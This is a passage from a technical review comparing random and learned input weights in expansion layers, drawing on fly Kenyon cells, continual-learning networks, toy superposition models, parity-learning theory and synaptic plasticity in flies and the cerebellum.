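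*Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies* (Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha, 2021) describes a network called the FlyModel. In one experiment, it had to learn ten kinds of handwritten digit and ten kinds of clothing, two kinds at a time, in a single pass through the data. A separate, fixed network first converted each image into 84 numbers. Each of 3,200 hidden cells added up ten of these numbers, chosen at random, and only the 160 most active cells stayed on. Learning strengthened the connections from these 160 cells to the correct output and left all other weights unchanged.

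After all ten tasks, the FlyModel classified 75% of test images correctly across the 20 classes. That was at least 19 percentage points better than any other continual-learning method tested, and 11 points below a network that learned all the classes together. On average, the FlyModel's accuracy on a task fell by 7 points between learning it and the end of training, compared with 27 points for elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and 24 points for a method that stores old examples. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the FlyModel reached 41%, again well ahead of the other methods.

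Shen and colleagues also tested versions that kept the same frozen random input weights but left all the hidden cells on. Averaged over two learning rules, accuracy fell from 64% with sparse activity to 7% with dense activity, so freezing the weights was not enough by itself. The learning rule also mattered. With sparse activity, accuracy was 54% when the readout was trained with ordinary gradient training and 75% with the other rule.

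In *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) tested whether the input weights have to stay frozen. They used backpropagation to train both layers of weights in a network called the SDMLP, which keeps only the k most active hidden neurons on. The hidden neurons had no biases, and each neuron's input weight vector had a fixed length and no negative entries. A separate, frozen network converted each image into 256 numbers. After pretraining on a large set of other images, the SDMLP learned CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each, or CIFAR-100 in 50 tasks.

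| Network | Input weights of the hidden layer | CIFAR-10, 1,000 neurons | CIFAR-10, 10,000 neurons | CIFAR-100, 1,000 neurons | CIFAR-100, 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyModel | Random and frozen | 70% | 82% | 36% | 58% |
| SDMLP | Learned | 70% | 71% | 39% | 43% |
| SDMLP with EWC | Learned, with a penalty on change | 83% | 86% | 42% | 51% |
| Ordinary MLP with EWC | Learned, with a penalty on change | 67% | 65% | 12% | 16% |

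An ordinary ReLU network without EWC reached only 21% on CIFAR-10, while a network trained on all the classes together reached 93%. With 256 inputs, the two layer sizes give expansion ratios of about 4 and 39, close to those of a transformer and a fly. At the smaller ratio, the SDMLP's learned input weights did as well as the FlyModel's frozen random ones on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on CIFAR-100. At the larger ratio, the frozen weights did clearly better, except on CIFAR-10 when the SDMLP also used EWC. This fits the theory, since a random expansion relies on having many neurons. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the SDMLP trained for many passes through each task and the FlyModel for only one. Without pretraining on other images, the small SDMLP also fell to 56% on CIFAR-10, against 69% for the small FlyModel.

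Sparse activity can protect learned input weights as well as readout weights. If a neuron is silent on every example of a new task, the gradient for all its weights is zero, so learning that task leaves the neuron unchanged. For this to help, different tasks have to activate different neurons, which a low coding level for each input doesn't guarantee. A network that kept only the ten most active of its 1,000 neurons, without the SDMLP's other restrictions, reached just 29% on CIFAR-10. A few neurons with large weights or biases were among the ten most active on almost every input, so each new task overwrote their weights.

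The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also remove the protection. Adam, a common choice for training language models, bases each change partly on earlier gradients, so it can keep changing a neuron's weights after the neuron falls silent. In an SDMLP with 1,000 neurons, replacing plain gradient descent with Adam reduced accuracy from 63% to 23%. Regardless of the optimiser, most SwiGLU neurons in a transformer receive at least a small gradient on every token, because they are almost never exactly silent.

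Bricken and colleagues also tried to train the SDMLP together with the image network that supplied its inputs. Many neurons died and the network failed at continual learning, probably in large part because the inputs to the expansion layer kept changing. Those inputs were fixed in all the successful experiments, although the benefit doesn't require freezing the layer's input weights. Fine-tuning every layer of a transformer changes the inputs to every MLP layer after the first, so an old input may activate different neurons in an MLP layer even if that layer's weights have hardly changed.

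## What training finds when a small layer must compute many functions

Random input weights can make every pairwise AND readable from one layer, but training can replace those weights. The changes are easiest to see in networks small enough for researchers to inspect every weight.

### A dense solution to the universal AND

In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained a ReLU layer and a linear readout together on the universal AND. The standard network had M = 1,000 neurons for N = 100 features, or about one neuron for every five of the 4,950 feature pairs. Exactly s = 3 features were active in each input. Nearly all pairs had no active member, so Newgas weighted the squared error to make the groups of pairs with zero, one and two active members count equally. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

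Each trained neuron took input from every feature, unlike neurons in the sparse construction by Hänni and colleagues. Each neuron's input weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the others, with no visible pattern in which features received which value. Every neuron contributed to the readout of every pair.

For any pair of features, the neurons fall into four classes according to their weights on the two. The table shows each class's output when the bias is 0.05 and no other features are active.

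| Class (weights on features 1 and 2) | Share of neurons | Neither active | Only 1 active | Only 2 active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1 and 0.1) | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 (0.1 and −0.25) | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 (−0.25 and 0.1) | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C (−0.25 and −0.25) | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly AND, and other combinations of the four classes give any other function of the two features.

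Other active features add noise to this readout, but on average they can't produce a false AND. As in the layer with dense Gaussian weights, a neuron's weight on an absent feature makes no difference, so if feature 2 is absent, A and B1 cancel on average, as do B2 and C. In the sparse construction, by contrast, the effect of other active features doesn't average out.

The next table compares the two designs for 1,000 neurons and three active features. The sparse design has a sampling probability of 0.1, and the dense design's readout is scaled so that a true AND averages 1. The table gives the average reading and its standard deviation over random choices of weights.

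| Active members of the pair | Sparse construction | Dense two-valued weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.1 ± 0.09 | 1 ± 0.02 |
| One | 0.2 ± 0.13 | 0 ± 0.06 |
| Neither | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0 ± 0.11 |

The dense design is much more accurate when one member is active. It is noisier when neither is, mainly because class C has only about 60 neurons to average over. With these simple readouts, the dense design has the lower squared error if the three cases are weighted equally, as they were in training. The sparse design would do better if every pair were weighted equally, since 4,656 of the 4,950 pairs have no active member.

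For large layers, Newgas estimates that the variance of the dense readout is proportional to s²/M, and that of the sparse one to s/(√M log²N). The dense design therefore has the lower variance as long as s grows more slowly than √M/log²N. The estimate relies on several unproved approximations and gives little information about the trained networks. At N = 100 and M = 1,000, the sampling probability in the original proof, log²N/√M, is 0.67 with natural logarithms, so that construction would not be sparse.

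Weight decay also favours dense solutions. Four neurons with weights of 1/4 can replace one with a weight of 1, which reduces the sum of the squared weights from 1 to 1/4. Even when Newgas supplied one neuron for each pair, training did not assign each pair its own neuron.

The dense circuit breaks down when too many features are active. With 100 features, this starts at about s = 10, mainly in layers with no more neurons than features. Some of these networks learned to output roughly 0.4(x1 + x2) for each pair. This is the best multiple of the plain sum if the cases of zero, one and two active features count equally, so the ReLUs were contributing nothing. In other networks, the input weights stayed at their random starting values and only the readout learned.

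Random input weights work fairly well when few features are active. Newgas's earlier post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, reports that freezing them and training only the readout raised the loss by only a constant factor. A comment on the post suggests that the loss is higher because some random weights are close to zero, so the neurons with those weights hardly distinguish one class from another, whereas neurons with two-valued weights always do.

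Training probably gains so little here because all features are alike in this task. Every pair matters equally and is equally likely to be active, so a neuron that combines features 12 and 340 is no more useful than one that combines 12 and 341. Training can improve the values of the weights, but there is no pattern to learn in which features belong together. The separation of the weights into two values also depends on the fixed number of active features. When Newgas varied that number during training, the weights separated less neatly.

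### An apparent success with 50 neurons and 100 functions

A second line of work uses a task without conjunctions. To test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, 2025) needed a network that computes more functions than it has neurons. They trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 features x. The features had values between −1 and 1, and most were zero on any given input.

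A fixed random embedding gave each feature its own direction in a vector of width 1,000. The neurons read this vector and added their output to it, and the transpose of the embedding then extracted the 100 results. Since the vector carried x through to the output, the neurons apparently had to supply only ReLU(x). A naive solution assigns one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss, so it seemed to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

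Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution they had found depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, so they introduced the term "compressed computation" to distinguish the two.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to the embedding. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not quite orthogonal, with a typical overlap of about 0.03. Reading the embedded vector therefore gives x − Cx instead of x, where the mixing matrix C comes from these overlaps. To correct for this, the neurons must produce ReLU(x) + Cx, which includes a linear mixture of all the features.

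A plain one-layer network trained on this target reproduced the original results. With C set to zero, its advantage over the naive solution disappeared. A network first trained with mixing also returned to the naive loss when Bhagat and colleagues continued its training without mixing, so mixing had not merely helped training find a good solution for the ReLUs. When they varied the strength of a random C, the loss was lowest at around 0.03, close to the overlaps in the original network.

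Without the mixing, a network with no biases cannot beat the naive solution, at least when one feature is active at a time. When a feature has positive value x, the network's output is x times a fixed list of 100 numbers. The lists for all 100 features form a matrix, which should be the identity. Since every list is a combination of the same 50 neurons' output weights, the matrix has rank at most 50. Any such matrix differs from the identity by a total squared error of at least 50, and the naive solution already achieves this minimum by getting 50 features right and missing the other 50.

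Mixing changes the target matrix to I + C. Its singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along different directions, are no longer all 1. Fifty neurons can then reproduce the 50 strongest directions and omit the weaker ones, which lowers the smallest possible error from 50 to about 29. Neurons that output zero for negative inputs also fail to reproduce the mixing for those inputs, but this adds only about 10 to the error. In the trained networks, the neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 strongest directions.

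Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the trained weights. A network they built by hand from the mixing matrix alone also beat the naive solution, but by less than the trained network did. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs without error bars. The control without mixing is still strong evidence against the original interpretation, and the rank argument also counts against it.

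### A shared code under a fourth-power loss

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a version of the task in which the trained network does share neurons among features. This version removed the connection that carried x past the neurons, and with it the mixing. The 50 neurons had to output ReLU(x) for 100 features, with two active on average. Under squared error, the network again learned half of the features and ignored the rest. When the loss was the average fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well.

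A case with one neuron and two features shows why the exponent in the loss matters. Suppose one of the features is active with value 1. A neuron that represents only the first feature has an error of 0 when that feature is active and 1 when the second is, so its average loss is 1/2 for any exponent. A shared neuron can output 1/2 for both features, which leaves an error of 1/2 on the active feature and 1/2 on the absent one. The squares of these errors add up to 1/2, so sharing has no advantage under squared error, but their fourth powers add up to 1/8, so sharing gives a lower loss when the exponent is 4.

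For a general exponent q, the shared neuron's loss is 2^(1 − q), which is below 1/2 when q is above 2. Consistent with this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that networks trained with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 all spread the error evenly over the features.

In the network trained with the fourth power, each feature had large positive input weights, about 0.34, on 5 to 7 neurons and weights of about −0.02 on all the others. Each neuron had large weights for 10 to 12 features. To test whether these sets of neurons identify the features, the experimenters moved the activity that one feature produced onto another feature's neurons. In every pair they tried, the strongest output switched to the second feature. The network also underestimated active features by about 19%, which reduces cross-talk into the outputs of absent ones.

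Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then rebuilt the network from three fitted numbers and a code, which lists the neurons each feature uses. One number set each feature's input weights to the neurons listed for it, and another set its weights to all the other neurons. The third scaled the readout, which was the pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them. They compared the trained code with codes they designed themselves, using five neurons per feature.

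| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1.00 |
| Trained code, three fitted numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed code, equal load on all neurons, overlaps evened out | 1.12 |
| Random code, overlaps evened out | 1.36 |
| Designed code, equal load on all neurons | 1.67 |
| Random code | 1.90 |
| Half of the features computed, half ignored | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

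Choosing each feature's neurons at random is therefore worse by less than a factor of two. Most of that difference comes from uneven overlaps. Two random sets of five neurons out of 50 share half a neuron on average, but about 7% of pairs share two or more. To even out the overlaps, the experimenters repeatedly swapped connections between features and kept the swaps that did not increase the sum of the squared overlaps. Each swap leaves every feature and every neuron with the same number of connections, so the average overlap can't change. The improvement comes from removing the largest overlaps, which matter most under a fourth-power loss. If doubling an overlap doubles the error it causes, the loss from that error grows sixteenfold.

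Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not describe how they built the random network, but its loss of 56 is about what a network that always outputs zero would have, since that network misses twice as many features as one that ignores half of them. The comparison shows that arbitrary weights compute nothing useful here. It is not evidence against random expansion, because it does not test a random expansion layer with a trained readout.

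So on this task, the neurons that code for each feature can be chosen at random, but the number of neurons per feature, the two weight values and the readout must all suit the task. A developing brain could get a suitable number of neurons per feature by fixing the number of connections per cell, as seems to happen in Kenyon cells, and leaving the choice of partners largely to chance.

### Signs of chosen conjunctions in the weights

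A network has more to learn in training when only some conjunctions matter. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks to detect whether any AND on a fixed list was true. In their first example, 16 inputs formed eight pairs, and the network had 16 hidden neurons and one output.

The signs of the trained weights showed which pairs were on the list. Among neurons with a positive output weight, the two members of a pair had nearly identical input weights. In one pair, for instance, both inputs had positive weights on the same six neurons, whose negative biases kept them inactive unless both inputs were on. Neurons with a negative output weight tended to have input weights of opposite signs for the two members, so they responded when only one was active and pushed the output towards "false". With enough training data,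 Adler and colleagues could recover almost every pair on the list by finding the columns of input weights that were most alike, ignoring signs.

They measured the effect more systematically with ANDs of four inputs, chosen at random from 32. With 64 neurons and only four ANDs to learn, each AND had on average 14 neurons with a positive output weight and positive weights on all four of its inputs. About half of the neurons had positive output weights, so if input weights were equally likely to be positive or negative, there would be only about two such neurons per AND. The average fell as the number of ANDs grew, because each neuron kept roughly equal numbers of positive and negative weights, which limited how many ANDs could have all their inputs positively weighted on the same neuron. Errors began when the average dropped to between 1.5 and 2, with about as many ANDs as neurons.

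Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these networks don't really compute in superposition, since they begin to fail at about one AND per neuron. But in the first example, training still spread every pair over several neurons and gave each neuron several pairs, even though two neurons were available for each pair, enough to compute each pair separately. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds overlapping solutions because there are many more of them than separate ones.

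### Sparse wiring from a dense start

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) asked in *Evolving the olfactory system with machine learning* whether training would produce the wiring of the fly's smell circuit. Their network had 500 receptor neurons of 50 types, 50 projection neurons and 2,500 Kenyon cells, and it sorted a million simulated odours into 100 classes. Each class combined two unrelated groups of odours. Every neuron initially connected to every neuron in the next layer, and the weights between these layers could not become negative.

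After training, the network was about 75% accurate, compared with 1% by chance. Each Kenyon cell had lost most of its 50 inputs, and the average number of strong inputs left was about 3 to 7, depending on the training settings. This count excludes weak connections, which the experimenters set to zero during training. Doing so did not reduce accuracy, and sparse wiring also emerged without it. Adding an inhibitory neuron modelled on the APL neuron raised the average from 6.7 to as much as 9.9. The optimum calculated by Litwin-Kumar and colleagues also rises with inhibition.

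Wang and colleagues found no discernible pattern in which inputs each Kenyon cell kept. In their main test, the input weights of two cells were on average no more similar than after shuffling. But this average depends only on how much each input contributes in total across the layer, so it can show whether some inputs are oversampled but not whether particular inputs tend to be grouped on the same cells. Grouping inputs would also have helped little with the random odour classes used in training, unlike with the natural odours a fly encounters.

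The match with the fly depends on the constraint on signs, which Wang and colleagues call the most critical element of the model. When they allowed negative connections from receptor neurons to projection neurons, accuracy stayed the same, but each projection neuron received a dense mixture of receptor types instead of a single one. Newgas's networks, whose weights could have either sign, also ended up dense. Sparse wiring in the sign-constrained models is therefore not evidence that an unconstrained MLP would become sparse.

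We also can't infer from the number of inputs which task shaped the circuit. When Wang and colleagues trained networks whose readout had to keep learning new odour classes, the Kenyon cells again ended up with about five inputs each. The two kinds of training give different numbers only in larger networks. Extrapolating to 1,000 receptor types, roughly the number in a mouse, gives about 106 inputs per cell when the classes are fixed and 7 when they keep changing. Estimates of the number of inputs per cell in the mouse's olfactory cortex range from 40 to 100.

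### Superposed inputs, deeper networks and other losses

The networks with shared codes mostly received each feature as a separate input, or through an embedding with far more dimensions than features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran a first test with 100 features in only 50 dimensions. They divided the standard deviation of the error across features by its mean, which gives about 1 when a network learns half of the features and ignores the rest. This ratio was 0.20 with 50 dimensions and 0.03 with 1,000 dimensions. With 1,000 features, 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, it was 0.06. Training still spread the error over all the features in both cases with fewer dimensions than features, but they did not check whether the networks learned the same kind of code.

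All of these networks also feed a readout directly, rather than passing approximate conjunctions to another layer that computes with them. It therefore remains unknown whether training would produce anything like the error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues.

The loss may matter most for transformers. Changing one exponent in the loss turned 50 dedicated neurons into a shared code, but language models use neither version. They learn from the probability they assign to the next token, and that signal reaches a middle MLP layer through the layers above it. Whether the signal favors moderate errors on many features or perfect answers on a few probably depends on the feature, and no experiment on these small networks has measured this.

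## Tasks on which learned input weights beat random ones

If each of the fly's 2,000 Kenyon cells samples 7 of 50 channels at random, many cells receive both channels of any given pair, but few or none receive all the channels of a larger set. On average, about 3.6 cells receive all of a given set of three, 0.3 all of a given set of four, and 0.02 all of a given set of five. It would take about 100,000 Kenyon cells to have an average of one for each set of five. If training can find the set that a task depends on, a trained layer needs only one neuron for it.

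These figures count only the cells that receive the whole set, but a readout can also combine cells that receive part of it. About 30 Kenyon cells receive exactly three of any given five channels. To see how much they can contribute, let z be +1 for an active input and −1 for an inactive one. The AND of five inputs is then

(1 + z1)(1 + z2)(1 + z3)(1 + z4)(1 + z5) / 32.

Multiplying this out gives 32 products with equal weights: a constant, 5 single inputs, 10 pairs, 10 triples, 5 sets of four and the product of all five. If the inputs are independent and active half the time, every product except the constant contributes equally to the variance. A readout that has all the single inputs, pairs and triples can therefore explain 25/31 of the variance, or 81%, even if no cell receives more than three of the five inputs.

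Kenyon cells that receive only some of the five inputs don't help compute the last product, z1z2z3z4z5. This product is the parity of the five inputs, which depends only on whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. (XOR is the parity of two inputs.) Parity is uncorrelated with any function that leaves out at least one of the five. So if each Kenyon cell's activity depends only on its own seven inputs, a weighted sum of the cells explains none of the parity's variance unless some cell receives all five inputs, and no cell does for about 98% of the possible sets of five.

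### The limit on any fixed layer

Better wiring could help with some parities, but not with most of them. Fifty inputs have 2,118,760 different parities of five, all uncorrelated with one another and therefore orthogonal. M fixed neurons span at most M dimensions, so the fractions of variance that the best readout explains for each parity add up to at most M. With 2,000 neurons the average fraction is below 0.1%, and raising it to 50% takes at least 1.06 million neurons.

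The number of training examples imposes the same limit. The readout's response is a sum of kernel functions, one per example, and the labels affect only the size of each term, so the functions for 2,000 examples also span at most 2,000 dimensions.

Besides parity, random features can also fail on a function that a single ordinary neuron computes. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) proved that if a weighted sum of random features approximates a target ReLU neuron with N Gaussian inputs to within a squared error of 1/50, the number of features multiplied by the largest readout weight must grow exponentially with N.

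The proof uses about 6N² ReLU neurons to build a wave-like function that varies along a single direction in the input. If the direction is random, this wave is almost uncorrelated with any function chosen beforehand. Random features that could approximate every one of these neurons could also approximate the wave, so they must fail on at least one neuron.

The target neuron in this theorem is extreme, with a weight vector of length N³ and a bias of up to about 6N⁴. The theorem leaves open whether a moderate number of features with enormous readout weights would be enough, although Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that it would not. They contrast random features with gradient training, which can learn a single ReLU neuron efficiently, but the guarantees they cite mostly cover neurons without a bias.

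### How training finds the relevant inputs

Finding the inputs for a single AND is easy. In the expansion above, each of the five relevant inputs has its own term with a weight of 1/32, while the other 45 inputs are uncorrelated with the AND. Given 1,000 random examples, a rule that keeps every input whose measured correlation exceeds half the expected value picks exactly the right five about 90% of the time. A gradient step uses the same correlations, so it can turn a general neuron into a detector for the set.

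No single input is correlated with parity. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) analysed how training can still learn it. To learn the parity of n out of N inputs, each of their neurons raises the weighted sum of all N inputs to the power n. Each input weight starts at +1 or −1, chosen at random.

When n = 2, the target is z1z2 and a neuron outputs a(w·z)², where a is its fixed output weight. Training increases the average of the output times the target. The gradient for weight j is the average of 2a(w·z)z1z2zj, which equals 2a·w2 for j = 1, 2a·w1 for j = 2, and zero for every other input. On average, the gradient changes only the two relevant weights, and weight decay shrinks the rest.

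The gradient on a single example, though, has a typical size of 2√N, and this noise hides the push until training averages over more than about N examples. For a parity of n inputs, the noise grows as N^((n−1)/2), so the number of examples has to grow as N^(n−1). Kou and colleagues prove that this number of examples is enough, apart from logarithmic factors, with a number of neurons that depends on n but not on N.

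They also list a result by Edelman and colleagues (2024) for networks whose neurons start with only K nonzero input weights. More of these neurons happen to start with a small set of inputs that includes the relevant ones, so training needs fewer examples, but the layer has to be wider. The table compares the three approaches for a parity of 5 out of 50 inputs. For the trained networks, it gives only the leading terms, without constants or logarithms.

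| Layer | Neurons | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features, explaining half the variance on average | At least 1.06 million | At least 1.06 million |
| Trained from dense weights | 2⁵ = 32 | 50⁴ = 6.25 million |
| Trained from sparse weights, K = 7 | (50/7)⁵ ≈ 18,600 | (7/5)⁴ × 50² ≈ 9,600 |

At this size, training from dense weights reduces the number of neurons needed, but probably not the number of training examples. Sparse starting weights resemble the fly's wiring, and the width of the network trained from them is close to the number of cells needed, on average, for one to sample the whole set. That number is about 100,000, which is higher than (N/K)ⁿ because the formula is accurate only when K is much larger than n.

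*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that training on parities builds step by step on earlier progress, even during long periods when the error hardly changes, rather than just picking out neurons that happened to start with useful weights. If training were such a random search, extra neurons would speed it up because each would add another chance of a useful start.

Some input distributions make the relevant inputs much easier to find. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) summarises a case from Daniely and Malach (2020) in which skew in some of the examples reveals which inputs matter. A trained network can then learn the task with polynomially many neurons and steps. But any fixed-feature method with polynomial dimension and weights has a hinge loss (a measure of classification error) of at least 1/3, where always outputting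 zero gives 1.

### What one gradient step can add

Random features also approximate products of just two inputs poorly if all the inputs vary at once. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) studied quadratic functions of N independent Gaussian inputs in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*. Their formula implies that a random layer explains none of the variance of the product x1x2 in the limit of large N, even with 40 or 400 neurons per input.

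This doesn't contradict the universal AND results, because those allow only a few features to be active together. In those results, the error of a dense random layer was about s/√M, where s is the number of active features. Here all N inputs are active, so s = N, and M has to be much larger than N² to keep the error small.

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved how much a single training step on the input weights can improve matters. Their target is a polynomial of degree p in N Gaussian inputs that depends on only r directions in the input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the separation is as follows:

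- With fixed random features, learning needs about N^p examples.
- With one gradient step on the input weights, followed by training of the readout, it needs about N²r + N·r^p examples and r^p neurons.

For N = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 4, random input weights need a trillion examples, while learned weights need about 2 million and a layer of 16 neurons.

The procedure first subtracts the best linear fit from the target values. It then takes one large gradient step, with weight decay strong enough to erase the random starting weights. To leading order, a neuron that started with weights w ends with weights proportional to Hw, where H is the average matrix of the target's second derivatives. For the target x1x2, Hw is (w2, w1, 0, …, 0). Every neuron then receives only inputs 1 and 2, with random weights on each, so the trained layer is still a random expansion, but of two inputs instead of a thousand.

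The theorem requires H to span all r directions, but for x1x2x3 it does not. The second derivative with respect to x1 and x2 is x3, which averages to zero, so H is zero and the first training step gets no information about the directions from second-order terms. Damian and colleagues show that some polynomials of degree p that don't meet the condition need about N^(p/2) examples even with gradient training, although their argument is partly heuristic. An AND of on-off inputs doesn't have this problem, because its output also correlates with single inputs and pairs of inputs.

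How much a gradient step helps also depends on the number of examples used to compute it. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed one step when the numbers of examples, inputs and neurons all grow in proportion. In this setting, the step adds nearly the same vector to every neuron's weights, scaled by the neuron's output weight, and this vector points towards the linear part of the target. After a small step, the readout does better than it did with random features but no better than the best linear model of the inputs. After a large step, it can beat that model, but only for some combinations of target and activation function.

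*Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) added a second step. If the two step sizes grow as M^α1 and M^α2, with both exponents below 1/2, the second step can add α2/(1/2 − α1) new directions, rounded down. For example, it can add two when α1 is 0.3 and α2 is 0.45, but none when α1 is 0.

A second step on fresh examples still finds only directions in which the target has a linear part. Reusing the first batch removes this restriction for suitable step sizes. The target x1x2 has no linear part in any direction, so with this few examples, training may have to reuse data to find x1 and x2.

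### Any input distribution, and when random features are enough

These separations all assume a particular distribution of inputs, so the advantage of training might depend on that choice. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved that the advantage can hold for every distribution. The target is an OR of m conjunctions, each over its own block of m² binary inputs. Any fixed feature map that makes all such functions linearly separable needs at least 2^(cm) dimensions, for some constant c. A ReLU network can learn them by taking one gradient step on the input weights and then training the readout as usual. The time this takes grows only as exp(m^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

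The algorithm adds random noise to the neurons' biases during the gradient step, so a few neurons respond to only a handful of positive examples. After the step, the weighted sum in such a neuron falls by about 1 for every active input condition that none of those examples contained. If the examples all satisfied a particular conjunction, these conditions include every one that would violate it. The neuron therefore counts possible violations, and the readout can combine many such neurons to approximate the conjunction.

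This settles a theoretical question more than a practical one, because the logarithmic factors are large. With all constants set to 1, exp(m^(2/3)·ln²m) falls below exp(m) only when m exceeds about 24 million.

Random features remain a good choice for several kinds of task that don't require the layer to find a few relevant inputs among many active ones. They can supply every pairwise AND when few features are active, and the toy networks trained on that task gained little from learning their input weights. Yehudai and Shamir prove that random features can learn low-degree polynomials, although the required width rises steeply with the degree. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) shows that random ReLU layers can make entire classes linearly separable if they are wide enough, and that the width needed depends on the geometry of the classes.

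### Learning at the input synapses of the brain circuits

A Kenyon cell with seven inputs can change their strengths, but it must grow new connections to receive input from the other 43 channels. If each cell had 20 inputs, about 15 of the 2,000 cells would receive all five channels in any given set, and learning could weaken the 15 unwanted inputs on each. This probably helps explain why, in a model by Litwin-Kumar and colleagues, supervised changes to the input synapses reduced errors only when each cell had more than about ten inputs. The changes also lowered the dimension available for new patterns.

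Real flies change these synapses. In experiments that Rudelt and colleagues review, the connection from a projection neuron to a Kenyon cell strengthened when the Kenyon cell became active shortly after the input and weakened when it became active before the input. The strengthening depends on the dopamine receptor Dop2R, which flies need to form long-term memories of a punished odour but not short-term ones. This is the strongest evidence in the review that learning at the input affects behaviour.

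Reward can act much faster. In honeybees and flies, pairing an odour with sugar a few times increased the calcium response in Kenyon-cell dendrites within 5 to 15 minutes, but punishment had no such short-term effect. When experimenters activated dopamine neurons directly, the response increased only if the odour was present at the same time.

The evidence from the cerebellum is less complete. Stimulating the whiskers or face of anaesthetised rodents can strengthen or weaken the synapses from mossy fibres onto granule cells. Facial stimulation normally weakened these synapses, but it strengthened them when experimenters blocked inhibition. Long-term learning in the part of the cerebellum that helps control balance and eye movements depends on plasticity at these synapses. Nobody has yet established whether training with a climbing-fibre signal changes how granule cells respond.

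Rudelt and colleagues propose two roles for this plasticity. In the first, which needs no reward, each cell strengthens the inputs that are active when it fires, while inhibition learns to cancel whatever the rest of the circuit already predicts. A cell with seven inputs could then come to detect the three or four that often occur together, without a separate error signal for each synapse. This rule would favour common combinations over useful ones, so it couldn't find a rare conjunction just because that conjunction predicts a shock.

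In the second role, input weights learned from reward and punishment store how important a stimulus is. The readout weights determine whether a fly approaches or avoids an odour, while the size of the Kenyon-cell response determines how strongly it reacts. When the response is large, small changes in the readout weights are enough to reverse the behaviour.

An experiment could test the first proposal fairly directly. If a fly or bee experiences two stimuli together and later learns that one of them predicts a reward, it also responds to the other. Nobody knows where in the brain the animal stores the link. Rudelt and colleagues suggest imaging the Kenyon cells, which form the expansion layer, and the projection neurons that feed them while the animal experiences the two stimuli together, then repeating the experiment with plasticity disabled at the synapses between these cells. If the Kenyon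 cells change while the projection neurons don't, and disabling the plasticity abolishes the effect, the expansion layer has learned which inputs belong together.

### What a layer loses by learning

The limit of M dimensions that rules out most parities also creates a trade-off when a layer specialises. Across any set of uncorrelated functions, the fractions of variance that readouts can explain add up to at most M. Training can concentrate this total on the functions an animal or network needs, but once the layer uses all of it, improving on one function means getting worse on others. Dorrell and Latham found this kind of trade-off for the fly's biased wiring.

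The trade-off is extreme in Damian and colleagues' network. After its one gradient step, it can learn any new polynomial on the same r directions from about r^p examples, regardless of N. For r = 2 and p = 4 this is about 16, again ignoring constants. But if the network trained on x1x2 and the next task is x3x4, the readout gets almost no information about inputs 3 and 4, because the step removed nearly all the weight on them. The original random layer would have learned both products equally slowly.

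Learning at the input can also damage old memories. Suppose a readout with weights w responds to an old pattern with w·h, where h is the pattern's activity in the expansion layer. If later learning changes the weights by Δw and the activity by Δh, the response changes by

Δw·h + w·Δh + Δw·Δh.

A frozen layer has only the first term, the interference between stored patterns. The other two terms arise because the layer's representation of the old pattern has changed.

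For example, suppose an odour activates 100 Kenyon cells, each with a readout weight of 0.01, giving a response of 1. If learning about other odours replaces 20 of these cells with cells whose readout weights are zero, the response falls to 0.8, although no readout weight has changed. In the cerebellum, such a change could affect many Purkinje cells, since according to Marr each granule cell contacts at least 300 of them. Each affected Purkinje cell would have to relearn the old pattern, which it could do only when the pattern occurred again.

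Some changes to the layer avoid this damage. If learning increases all of an odour's Kenyon-cell responses by half, every readout's response to that odour also increases by half, and a fly that approached the odour before still does. Plasticity that stores only the importance of an odour could therefore leave existing associations largely intact. But long-term memory in flies also recruits additional Kenyon cells, which may already respond to other odours. Rudelt and colleagues note that stronger responses may make similar odours harder to tell apart, and cite evidence that artificially releasing octopamine, a neuromodulator involved in reward, had this effect in flies.

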